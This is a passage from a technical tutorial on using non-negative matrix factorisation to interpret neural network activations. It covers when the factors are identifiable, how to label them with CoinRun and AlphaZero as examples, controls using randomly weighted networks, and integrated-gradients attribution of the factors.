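This flexibility seems to matter for concepts with many values, such as animals or countries. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods, including mixtures of factor analysers, on six concepts in four language models. They drew points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activations towards those points and scored the resulting text. Representations with a centre and several directions steered the text more reliably than single directions did, and covered more of the concept. Much of the advantage came from the centre rather than the choice of directions, and no method consistently beat an ordinary prompt. NMF has no separate centre, so it would need a factor present in every situation, which makes the other factors harder to determine.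 A small game-playing network may have simpler parts than a language model, but that needs checking.

Finally, the parts must appear separately enough in the recorded situations. This assumption depends on the data as well as the network, and it can fail even when the other four hold exactly.

### The same activations from different groups

Take two groups of units with the patterns (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and suppose that the agent only ever visits situations with the coefficients (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). The recorded matrix has two exact factorisations:

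$$
\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1&3\\2&1&2&6\\2&1&1&3\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&3\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}4&2&1&3\\2&1&2&6\end{pmatrix}.
$$

One solution has two disjoint groups of units, and the other has two groups that each span all four units. Both are non-negative, have rank 2 and fit with zero error, so the NMF objective does not distinguish between them. Infinitely many solutions lie in between, because (2, 1, $t$, 3$t$) and (2$s$, $s$, 1, 3) also fit for any $s$ and $t$ from 0 to ½. More frames would not rule out any of these solutions if they all contained the two disjoint groups in ratios between 2:1 and 1:2.

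A factorisation is identifiable if the data rule out such alternatives. Formally, every other exact non-negative factorisation $X=W'H'$ of the same rank must satisfy

$$W'=W\Pi D,\qquad H'=D^{-1}\Pi^{\top}H,$$

where the permutation matrix $\Pi$ reorders the factors and the diagonal matrix $D$ rescales them. Order and scale are always arbitrary, since doubling a factor and halving its coefficients changes nothing. Without any constraints, no factorisation is identifiable, because $WH=(WQ)(Q^{-1}H)$ for every invertible matrix $Q$. Non-negativity excludes most choices of $Q$, but in this example it does not exclude enough.

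*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) describes an exact test for whether the data determine the factors when there are two. Each factor must have a unit that the other does not use, and each must occur in a situation where the other is absent. The disjoint groups meet the first condition but not the second, because both groups occur in all three situations. The earlier worked example passed because its six situations included each group alone.

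### Separability and the sufficiently scattered condition

With more than two factors, a geometric picture helps. If we rescale each situation's coefficients to add up to one, then with three factors each situation is a point in a triangle whose corners represent the pure factors. A situation with equal amounts of all three lies in the centre, and a situation without factor 1 lies on the side opposite corner 1.

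Separability requires a recorded situation at every corner. For each factor $k$ there must be a situation $i$ with

$$W_{ik}>0\quad\text{and}\quad W_{i\ell}=0\ \text{ for all }\ell\neq k .$$

In a game, this means that at least one row contains only the coin factor, another contains only the enemy factor, and so on.

The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker. The situations need not reach the corners, but the outline around them must enclose the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle. For $r$ factors the condition is

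$$\Big\{x\in\mathbb{R}^r:\ \sum_k x_k\ \ge\ \sqrt{r-1}\,\|x\|_2\Big\}\subseteq \operatorname{cone}(W^{\top}),$$

where $\operatorname{cone}(W^{\top})$ contains all non-negative combinations of the rows of $W$. There is also a requirement that excludes borderline cases. The cone must not fit inside any rotated or reflected copy of the non-negative region, apart from the region itself.

Suppose the situations have the coefficients (3, 1, 0) in all six possible orders. No factor ever occurs alone, but the condition still holds because the outline encloses the circle with room to spare. With (2, 1, 0) in all six orders, the outline only just touches the circle, and an upside-down triangle encloses the situations as tightly as the original one. Each coefficient in the upside-down solution is two thirds of the situation's total, minus the original coefficient, so (2, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 2). Each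 new factor is likewise two thirds of the sum of all three patterns, minus the original pattern. If the three groups share no units, these new patterns contain negative entries, so NMF excludes them but semi-NMF allows them.

The activations therefore have to restrict the patterns as well as the coefficients. Fu and colleagues present a theorem that an exact NMF is identifiable if both $W$ and $H^{\top}$ are sufficiently scattered. Any change that spreads the coefficients further apart then makes one of them negative, and any change that draws them together makes an entry in the patterns negative. With two factors, the set on the left of the formula fills the whole non-negative region, so the sufficiently scattered condition is equivalent to separability.

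### Which conditions activations are likely to meet

Rectified activations help because many of them are exactly zero. If unit $j$ is zero in situation $i$, then every term $W_{ik}H_{kj}$ must be zero, so each factor is either absent from that situation or does not use that unit. The theorem requires sufficiently scattered matrices, which have at least $r-1$ zeros for each factor. With 36 factors over AlphaZero's 256 channels, each factor would have to leave at least 35 channels unused and be absent from at least 35 rows.

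Even hundreds of thousands of rows may not meet the requirement on rows, because zeros in a game do not occur at random. If enemies only appear in levels that also have saws, thousands of rows may leave the same gap. Fu and colleagues report that $r-1$ zeros per factor were enough with very high probability, but they used random matrices with 500 rows and placed the zeros at random. The requirement on units may be harder to meet, because there are far fewer units and a network can reuse a channel in many patterns.

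A factor that is present in every situation rules out full identifiability, however many zeros the others have. Call it $a$, perhaps a pattern for the background, and let $b$ be any other factor. For a small enough $\varepsilon$, the analyst can make the replacement

$$W_{\cdot a}\leftarrow W_{\cdot a}-\varepsilon W_{\cdot b},\qquad H_{b\cdot}\leftarrow H_{b\cdot}+\varepsilon H_{a\cdot}$$

without changing $WH$ or making any entry negative. The pattern for coins can thus absorb some of the background. The same happens with the roles of units and situations exchanged, if one factor uses every unit that another factor uses.

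Checking the full condition is NP-hard, but a partial test can show that it fails. The analyst tries to maximise $\|x\|_2^2$ over vectors $x$ whose entries sum to one and for which $Wx$ has no negative entries. Any value above 1 proves that $W$ is not sufficiently scattered. In the example with three recorded situations, $x=(2,-1)$ gives $\|x\|_2^2=5$. If the search finds nothing above 1, the condition may still fail. The analyst must also decide which tiny entries to count as zeros.

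### When the data determine only some of the factors

A factorisation can be useful even if it is only partly identifiable. Adding a fourth situation, (2, 1, 0, 0), to the three above forces every solution to contain that pattern, because it shows the coin group alone. The enemy pattern remains uncertain, since (0, 0, 1, 3) and (1, 0.5, 1, 3) both still fit. However, the enemy factor's coefficients are now fixed up to scale, while the coin factor's are not. An analyst can therefore be sure how the enemy factor rises and falls across the recorded situations without knowing which units belong to it.

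Gillis and Rajkó prove a general version of this result. The data determine the pattern of factor $k$ if some situation contains factor $k$ alone and the other $r-1$ factors are linearly independent on the units that factor $k$ does not use. The first condition isn't enough by itself. In one of their examples, the data for three situations are (2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2), and each could be a factor. But the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) also reproduce the data exactly, and they split (2, 1, 1, 0) into two parts. The second condition fails for (2, 1, 1, 0) because it leaves only one unit unused, and two other factors can't be linearly independent on one unit. Gillis and Rajkó provide a program that looks for identifiable factors, but their theorems assume an exact fit, which recorded activations rarely allow.

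### Semi-NMF, minimum volume and noise

Semi-NMF lets factors have entries of either sign, so non-negativity no longer restricts the patterns. In the triangle picture, the corners can move outwards any distance and the triangle still contains every situation. Vu Thanh and colleagues point out that when the factors are unrestricted and the coefficients add up to one, a factorisation is never identifiable without a further condition. This matters for language models because research on network activations has largely focused on semi-NMF, according to Barez and colleagues.

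One remedy is to put the outer limit back. Vu Thanh and colleagues confine each entry of a factor to an interval, for example between the lowest and highest values in the data for that unit. Another is to choose the smallest triangle, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, that contains the data. This is minimum-volume NMF:

$$\min_{W,H}\ \det(HH^{\top})\quad\text{such that}\quad X=WH,\quad W\ge 0,\quad \sum_k W_{ik}=1 .$$

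If $W$ is sufficiently scattered and the factors are linearly independent, the solution is unique up to the order of the factors. $H$ needs no zeros and may have negative entries. This result requires each situation's coefficients to sum to one, which suits activations poorly because their overall strength varies. In *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) instead require each factor's coefficients to sum to one across all situations, and they prove that the result still holds. This change loses no generality because the scale of a factor is arbitrary.

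When the condition fails, minimum volume may still single out one answer, and that answer can be wrong. In the example with three situations, after every situation and factor is rescaled to sum to one, $\det(HH^{\top})$ is 0.35 for the disjoint groups and 0.04 for the overlapping ones, so the method picks the overlapping groups even if the network has disjoint ones. The sparsity step that Shafran and colleagues use, set to keep two entries per factor, would favour the disjoint groups. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (Vu Thanh, 2024) describes minimum volume as favouring features that lie close together. Either preference may be reasonable, but here the activations fit both answers, so the result depends on which preference is used.

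Noise weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the six situations with three factors have coefficients (0.68, 0.32, 0) in all orders. They pass the sufficiently scattered condition, but an error that shrinks the largest coefficient to 0.66 makes the upside-down triangle smaller than the true one. Minimum volume then returns the wrong factors. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, prove that the method tolerates noise if the situations are spread more widely:

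$$\Big\{x\in\mathbb{R}^r_{+}:\ \sum_k x_k\ \ge\ p\,\|x\|_2\Big\}\subseteq\operatorname{cone}(W^{\top}),\qquad 1\le p<\sqrt{r-1}.$$

A smaller $p$ requires the situations to be more widely spread, and $p=1$ is separability, the only value allowed for two factors. With three factors, the upper limit on $p$ is about 1.41, and the (3, 1, 0) situations satisfy the condition down to about 1.30. The error in the recovered factors then grows at most with the square root of the noise, or in proportion to the noise when the situations come very close to the corners.

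The theorem is still far from a guarantee for recorded activations. It assumes that the noise stays below a limit in every situation, not just on average, so one rare event that the model fits badly breaks the assumption. The tolerated noise is also inversely proportional to the rank to the power 4.5, so going from 4 factors to 36 divides it by almost 20,000 if everything else in the bound stays equal. The method may do much better in practice than these worst-case bounds. Barbarino and colleagues do not require the factors to be non-negative, so their result also applies to layers with negative activations. They acknowledge that semi-NMF would be a more accurate name for this version, and that analysts often use a variant with non-negative factors.

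### Agents that limit their own data

A policy's actions influence which situations appear in the recorded data. A competent platform-game agent rarely stands beside an enemy for long, and if it runs at full speed most of the time, patterns for speed will be present in most frames. Training levels can also add regularities. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, near the wall where the level ends. If activity for the coin and the wall always rises in the same proportion in the recorded rows, the two form a single factor. If the proportion varies but both are always present, the factors are ambiguous in the same way as in the example above. Giving each position its own row helps only if the network represents the coin and the wall at different positions.

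In 2021, researchers trained CoinRun agents on ordinary levels, then tested them with the coin moved from the wall at the end of the level to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end. The published CoinRun agent, whose third-layer patterns correspond to objects such as coins and saws, did the same. Agents ran to the end without the coin less often if some of their training levels had a randomly placed coin.

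This behaviour was surprising because the earlier analysis of the published agent had found a clear coin factor, and the coin seemed to raise the value estimate. The group repeated the analysis on the altered levels. Several factors now responded to images with coins, some of which also contained saws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins in every context. The coin generally no longer received a positive attribution (a positive share of the value estimate). The group described the evidence from the factors as somewhat inconclusive. The evidence was clearer in one playthrough, where the value estimate rose far more when the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than in response to the coin.

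Jacob Hilton, who had helped the group with the analysis tools, agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but he objected that the group had used the altered levels both to select the important directions in its network and to calculate their attributions. A coin direction might therefore still contribute to the value estimate, but too weakly to be selected. He suggested selecting the directions on ordinary levels and calculating their attributions on the altered ones. If the coin direction turned out to matter less, it could be because the layers below activated it less or because the layers above gave it less influence on the value estimate. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both. He also pointed out that more had changed than the position of the coin, because the altered levels came from a version of the game without the squares in the top-left corner that the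 published agent had seen in training.

The objection applies to the factors but not to the behavioural result. It also explains why a factor that disappears in new situations is hard to interpret. The network may have stopped using the pattern, or the new data may have led the factorisation to divide the same activity differently.

### Checks on the stability of the factors

The easiest check is to compare several random starts, as when choosing the rank. If they give different factors with the same error, the factorisation is not identifiable. Gillis and Rajkó caution that repeated runs can reveal this problem but in general cannot find all the solutions, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. An average similarity can also hide important differences between solutions. In the example, matching factors in the disjoint and overlapping solutions have cosine similarities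 of 0.82 and 0.94. The average of 0.88 looks like good agreement, but only the disjoint solution has separate groups. Analysts should therefore also compare which units each factor uses.

Comparing factorisations at several ranks is useful here too. A coin pattern that appears at ranks 6, 8 and 10 is more credible than one that appears only at rank 8.

In a split-sample check, the analyst factorises two halves of the data separately and matches the resulting factors. The split should be by episode, because a random split of frames would put near-copies in both halves. Even then, both halves share any gap in the agent's experience. If coins never appear away from the wall, both factorisations will blend coins and the wall in the same way. Splitting by content, for example into levels with and without enemies, is a harder test.

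To fill the gap, the analyst needs states from outside the agent's usual behaviour. The CoinRun network takes a single image, so it can process frames that the agent would never have reached by itself. These can come from random actions, another agent or edited levels that show one object at a time. If an edited level produces the activations (2, 1, 0, 0) and $H$ is held fixed, the disjoint factors reproduce them exactly, but the best non-negative combination of the overlapping factors leaves an error of 33 per cent of the sum of squares. The analyst can therefore reject the overlapping factors using one new frame, even though they fitted every frame of ordinary play.

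Unusual states can also make the network behave unusually, so a poor fit there does not by itself prove that the original factors were wrong for ordinary play. A crossed comparison, which extends Hilton's suggestion, helps with this problem. The analyst finds one set of factors in ordinary states and another in unusual ones, then measures the activity and attributions of both sets in both kinds of state. If the coin factor from ordinary levels is still active in altered levels but is missing from the factors found there, the new factorisation has divided the activity differently. If it is no longer active, the layers below have responded differently to the coin.

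## Naming the factors

A factor that passes the stability checks still needs a name. A wrong name is easy to miss, because people readily find a common theme in a small set of pictures.

### From coefficients to a label

To label a factor, the analyst usually starts by sorting its column of $W$ and looking at the screen patches that correspond to the few rows with the highest coefficients. If nearly all these patches contain a coin, the analyst labels the factor "coin". Limiting how many patches come from the same episode or position helps prevent a single coin from filling the whole set.

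To see the coefficients that sorting leaves out, the analyst makes a map by laying the coefficients for one observation over the image. If a factor labelled "coin" is also active at a box, or is active at only one of two coins, the label needs to change.

If a program can read the state of the game, the analyst can check a label against every recorded situation. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, did this for sparse autoencoders. The underlying networks were two small language models, which had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The team wrote a test for each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and counted a feature as "on" when its coefficient exceeded a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Precision $P$ is the share of "on" cases in which the property holds. Recall $R$ is the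 share of the property's cases in which the feature is on. Their combination

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

is high only if both are high. For a list $G$ of properties, coverage is the average of the best score that any feature $k$ reaches at any threshold:

$$\mathrm{Cov}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\ \max_{k,\,t}\ F_1\big(W_{ik}>t\cdot\max_{i'}W_{i'k}\,;\ g\big).$$

The same calculation works for NMF coefficients, but it can only confirm names that someone thought to list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions.

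### Sixteen labels for one CoinRun layer

The published CoinRun agent dates from 2020. Its developers trained it for about 2 billion time steps, after which it failed roughly one level in 200. It has five convolutional layers, which they call 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, followed by three fully connected layers. The readable patterns are in layer 2b. Earlier layers seemed to hold memorised colour configurations, and later ones seemed to mix combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

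This convenient arrangement is partly a result of the design. The researchers started from an architecture with 12 convolutional layers, and they thought that reducing it to 5 had concentrated the object patterns in a single layer. A policy designed without interpretation in mind may spread the same patterns over several layers.

The team sampled a few thousand observations, reduced the 32 channels of layer 2b to 16 factors, and labelled each one after looking at its strongest examples.

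| Subject | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and steps | short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step |
| Platforms | left end of platform (two factors); right end of platform (two factors); left end of platform or bottom/right of screen? |
| Boxes | left edge of box; top left corner of box |
| Coins, hazards and the agent | coin; buzzsaw obstacle; buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right |
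| Screen edges and speed display | velocity info or left edge of screen; top/right edge of screen |

The researchers added the question mark themselves. Eleven of the 16 labels describe only scenery or the edges of the screen. None is for enemies moving left, which the agent has to dodge, although the researchers did find a factor for them when they factorised attributions instead of activations.

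Several labels join two unrelated things with "or", and position explains some of these pairings. The agent and the speed display always appear in the same places, so a channel can serve one purpose there and another elsewhere without ambiguity. To find such cases, the researchers picked the observation with the strongest response at each position. The resulting picture for the coin factor was mostly blank on the left, where coins never appear, except for a response to the speed display. A list of the strongest examples overall could easily have missed that response. In a game with a fixed screen layout, a label should therefore include the region where it applies.

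The researchers also noticed that the factors were close to one-hot, meaning that nearly all of a factor's weight fell on one channel. One way to measure this is the largest entry's share of the factor's sum of squares:

$$c_k=\frac{\max_j H_{kj}^2}{\sum_j H_{kj}^2}.$$

The share is 1 for a factor that consists of a single channel, 0.8 for the pattern (2, 1, 0, 0) and 0.53 for (4, 2, 1, 3). Naming a factor with a share near 1 is almost the same as naming a channel. Someone who looked through the 32 channels one by one would probably have come up with most of the same labels. The factorisation shortened the list and helped pick out the relevant channels, but it found little grouping among them.

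This suggests that many single channels in layer 2b of the CoinRun agent already correspond to something recognisable, which makes the agent a poor test of whether NMF can find recognisable features in a layer whose channels are ambiguous. The repeated labels also suggest that some names are too coarse. NMF can combine channels that rise and fall together into one factor with little added reconstruction error, so the separate factors called "left end of platform" probably respond to different kinds of platform end, or to the same kind in different surroundings.

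### Labels on a chess board

AlphaZero's network was a harder case. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* factorises each of 20 layers into 36 factors, which makes 720 to name. The researchers drew each factor's coefficients as a map over 50 randomly selected positions. Random positions show a factor's ordinary behaviour as well as its extremes, so labels based on them suffer less from the problems of using top examples.

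Most of the factors that could be named are in the early layers. They include factors for the player's diagonal moves and for the opponent's. A factor in layer 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. Another seems to rate the current player's possible moves, and it marks a square where the opponent has left a queen undefended.

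The label for the layer 3 factor is more informative than "coin" because it predicts that the coefficient should rise with the number of pieces that can reach a square, which a chess program can calculate exactly. The researchers report that their interpretations held in most of the random positions, but they would treat an interpretation as definitive only after a quantitative test.

Besides a poor choice of rank, the researchers suggest two reasons why most factors in the later layers have no name. Activations stored at a square may no longer describe that square, which would make a map over the board misleading. Or a factor may represent something too complex to understand without understanding the earlier factors that feed into it. Some of these factors may instead be artefacts of the factorisation and have no good name.

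The same study shows how a correlation can suggest the wrong label. The researchers calculated the covariance of single activations with each piece on each square, over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation in the first layer belongs to the central square e4, and only nearby squares can affect it. Yet it also covaried with rooks in two corners of the board, because it responds to a local arrangement of pieces that occurs mostly in the opening, when the rooks have not yet moved. The network's wiring rules out the rooks as a cause here, but an analyst could not rule them out this way in a later layer, where every square can affect every activation.

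A name also applies to only one layer. One channel at e4 detects an opposing bishop in the first layer, but in later layers the same channel responds to an opposing pawn and then to a knight that attacks e4.

### What the top examples leave out

One of the CoinRun researchers later noted that the factor called "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" often responds to platforms that have no saw, even though all its top examples contain saws.

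Suppose a platform adds 3 to a factor's coefficient and a saw adds 1. The recordings contain 980 positions with only a platform, 20 with both and 20 with only a saw, giving coefficients of 3, 4 and 1 respectively. The 20 positions with the highest coefficients therefore all show both a platform and a saw. Platforms are so common in the game that they look like background, so an analyst may well call this a saw factor even though platforms account for most of its activity.

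The $F_1$ score helps here if the analyst computes it for both names. With the threshold at half the maximum, the factor is on at 1,000 positions. It scores 0.04 as a saw detector, with a precision of 2 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, and 1 as a platform detector. Raising the threshold to 80 per cent of the maximum increases the saw score to 0.67, because only the strongest activations then count as on. A good score for one name is therefore weak evidence until the analyst has also scored the alternatives.

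The remedy is to divide the non-zero coefficients into bands and sample examples from each. Here, the middle band would contain platforms without saws. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a language model wrote and scored the labels, and the scores fell significantly when the scoring used only random pieces of text instead of a mixture of random and top examples. The learned features still consistently beat the baselines, so the labels had some value, but the top examples had made them look better than they were.

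Even a label that fits every band describes the object a person sees, and the network may respond to something simpler. In one CoinRun frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay next to a wall, and the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent as if a coin had appeared. The researchers suspect that the agent recognises objects by small configurations of pixels. They also tried another common labelling method, using gradient ascent to create images that activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. For every layer after the first, they got only featureless clouds of colour, which reliance on small pixel configurations would also explain. "Coin" is a fair name for what the factor detects in ordinary levels, but we cannot predict from it how the factor will respond to a new background.

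### Labels that fit an untrained network

With enough factors and enough candidate names, some will match by chance. Testing AlphaZero's 720 factors against 100 properties of the board would involve 72,000 correlations. Even if none of them were real, about 3,600 would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead fish responding to photographs of people. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Without a correction for the number of tests, some principal components of the model's activations correlate significantly with whether a film review is positive. A standard correction, such as dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, deals with this problem.

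A harder problem is that an untrained network can contain real structure from its input. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained policies to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some policies received camera images, and others received short codes from a separate network that had learned to compress such images without any information about reward. The team projected each policy's activations onto three principal components and coloured the points by reward. In both kinds of trained policy, situations with similar rewards lay close together. The same was true of a policy with random weights if it received the codes, for all four ways of drawing the weights, but not if it received images.

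The codes already had a structure that followed closeness to reward, and random layers passed it on. In this task the reward rises as the gripper approaches the object, so any code that records where things are will roughly follow the reward. An analyst who saw only the trained policy with codes might have labelled a component "closeness to reward" and wrongly credited it to training. The comparison relies on looking at a few plots and uses PCA rather than NMF, but it shows that a readable pattern in a policy may not come from reinforcement learning at all.

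Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later found the same effect on a larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a label for each sampled feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated that feature. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. When the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise, the scores fell almost to chance. So the labels for the random copies were accurate, but they described regularities in the text. The random copies' features tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas the trained models' features became less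 tied to particular words in later layers.

Karvonen and colleagues got a very different result for board games. For chess, coverage was 0.48 with the trained model and 0.11 with random weights. A second score, for rebuilding the whole board from features with at least 95 per cent precision, was 0.85 with the trained model and 0.01 with random weights. For Othello, the gap in coverage was smaller, at 0.52 and 0.27. Heap and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of data differ because concepts in language are rare, while useful chess concepts need not be.

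The type of label may matter as well. The chess and Othello models read lists of moves and never see the board, so they have to compute where a piece stands, whereas a word is already in the input. If this is the reason, a CoinRun label such as "left end of platform" is weak evidence of learning, since random filters might also respond to a distinctive edge in the image. AlphaZero's count of attackers is stronger evidence, because the input contains the pieces but not the count.

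### Controls for a set of labels

The random-weights control runs the whole procedure again on untrained copies of the policy, using the same recorded observations, the same rank and the same labelling method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of the labels for the trained network, for example their average $F_1$, and let $T_b$ be the score for random copy $b$ out of $B$. The p-value is

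$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. The paper applies the test to simple classifiers that predict a review's sentiment from the activations of a trained language model. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from classifiers trained on random copies.

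The randomisation method also matters. Heap and colleagues found that copies with random weights drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix resembled the trained model more closely than the same model did before training, so matched weights are the stricter control. An analyst can also randomise a single layer, or use a partly trained policy to see when a pattern appears.

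Shuffling takes less compute because it needs no second network. If the analyst shuffles each column of $X$ separately, every unit keeps its range of values but no longer varies together with the others. Factors that reappear unchanged do not depend on units being active together. The CoinRun factors that are nearly single channels would probably reappear in this way. A different shuffle keeps the factors but breaks the link between coefficients and images, so each factor's "top examples" are random patches. If people still find convincing labels for these patches, the game's scenery is repetitive enough to make almost any label fit. As in a split-sample check, the analyst should shuffle whole episodes rather than single frames.

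The people who judge the labels should not know which patches come from the trained policy and which from a control. It also helps if one person writes a label from some of the examples and another uses it to predict which of the remaining patches have high coefficients. Without this test, judgements of readability vary a great deal. When two CoinRun researchers scored the same agent's features without being shown how many levels it had trained on, one called 52.5 per cent interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent.

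If the analyst can edit the observation, they can test a factor's name directly, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* recommends this kind of validation. In the example with saws and platforms, erasing the saw from an image that contains both would lower the coefficient from 4 to 3, while erasing the platform would lower it to 1.

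## Weighting the factors by their effect on the output

A factor can be stable, correctly named and strongly active without affecting what the policy does. NMF keeps the patterns that account for most of a layer's activity, because these reduce the reconstruction error most, but later layers may hardly respond to them. To find the factors that affect the policy's behaviour, the analyst has to include the network's output in the calculation, either after the factorisation or as part of it.

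### An active factor without effect

The matrix of six situations used earlier to introduce NMF has the exact factors (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3). Suppose the next layer computes one output from the four units, such as the preference for jumping over running, with the weights $u=(1,-2,0,0.1)$. The first factor accounts for 50 of the matrix's total sum of squares of 120, or 42 per cent, but it contributes nothing to the output because 2 × 1 and 1 × (−2) cancel. In all six situations, the output is 0.3 times the second factor's coefficient.

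Testing the first two units one at a time gives a very different impression from testing them together. In the situation (4, 2, 1, 3), the output is 4 − 4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. Setting only the first unit to zero changes the output to −3.7, and setting only the second to zero changes it to 4.3. Setting both to zero leaves it at 0.3.

The answers differ because an exact factorisation allows the same output to be added up in two ways:

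$$y_i=\sum_j X_{ij}u_j=\sum_k W_{ik}\Big(\sum_j H_{kj}u_j\Big).$$

The first sum has one term per unit, while the second has one term per factor, and the effects of a factor's units can cancel inside its bracket. Here the brackets are 0 and 0.3.

Both answers are useful. In the recordings, the first unit is always twice as active as the second, so the factor-level answer describes what happens when the group rises and falls as usual. The unit-level test breaks this ratio and creates a state that the network may never reach, but it reveals a dependence that would matter if a new level activated the first unit alone.

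The measured effects depend on which factorisation is used. In the earlier example with three situations, the overlapping factors (4, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 2, 6) fitted as well as the disjoint ones. With the weights $u$, the overlapping factors have effects of 0.3 and 0.6, so both would seem to matter. The analyst should therefore establish whether the data determine the factors before ranking them by effect.

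### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

A real network has no fixed weights $u$ between a hidden layer and the output, because the layers in between are nonlinear and the output's sensitivity to a unit changes with the situation. One substitute is the gradient at the current activations, multiplied by each activation, but it fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so this method gives $x$ no credit for the rise, even though $x$ caused all of it.

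Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows the output all the way from a baseline. Let $a$ hold all the layer's activations for one observation, $a'$ the baseline activations, and $F$ the part of the network that leads from this layer to one output. The attribution of activation $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(a_j-a'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The calculation averages the gradient along the straight line from $a'$ to $a$ and multiplies the average by the distance between the two. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

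The attributions always add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j=F(a)-F(a').$$

This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says it gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes it as a full accounting of the change. A second property is that an activation with no influence on the output gets an attribution of zero. With the weights $u$ and a baseline of zero, the attributions for (4, 2, 1, 3) are 4, −4, 0 and 0.3, which add up to 0.3.

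For the CoinRun agent, the researchers used a baseline with all activations in layer 2b set to zero and approximated the integral with ten points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output. The CoinRun agent's value estimate at the baseline is roughly as large as its average value estimate, so the attributions explain only how much the value estimate for an observation differs from the estimate at the baseline.

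Ten points is fewer than the 20 to 300 evaluations that Sundararajan and colleagues mention. In the example above, the points $\alpha=0.1,0.2,\dots,1$ give an attribution of 0.8 instead of 1 if the software treats the slope at the kink as zero, as is common. Comparing the sum of the attributions with $F(a)-F(a')$ reveals this kind of error with almost no extra computation.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the factors. If an output is the smaller of two activations, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the activations could change, gives each half. Setting either activation to zero would make the output zero, so a removal test would give each full credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the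 first two answers somewhat subjective. A claim that a factor carries 30 per cent of a decision should therefore include the name of the method used.

The same calculation can be applied to factors. If $g_{ij}$ is the average gradient for unit $j$ in situation $i$, the baseline is zero and $E=X-WH$ is the reconstruction error, then

$$\sum_j X_{ij}g_{ij}=\sum_k W_{ik}\Big(\sum_j H_{kj}g_{ij}\Big)+\sum_j E_{ij}g_{ij}.$$

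Each factor's attribution is the net amount after any cancellation among its units. The last term is the part of the output that the factors do not explain. For a convolutional layer, these amounts sum to $F(a)-F(0)$ over all positions in an observation.

### Factorising the attributions

The CoinRun researchers accounted for the output earlier, by factorising the attributions themselves. They computed the attribution of the value estimate to every channel at every position and arranged the results like activations, with the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Both rows share the same factors, so a saw factor can have one coefficient for raising the value estimate and another for lowering it. The researchers describe these two effects as good news and bad news.

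With four factors, NMF on the attributions picked out a saw, a coin, an enemy moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. The researchers judged these more salient than the first four factors from activations. Of the 16 activation factors, 11 corresponded to scenery or screen edges. The improvement makes sense because a channel that responds strongly to platforms but barely changes the value estimate has small attributions, so leaving it out adds little to NMF's reconstruction error.

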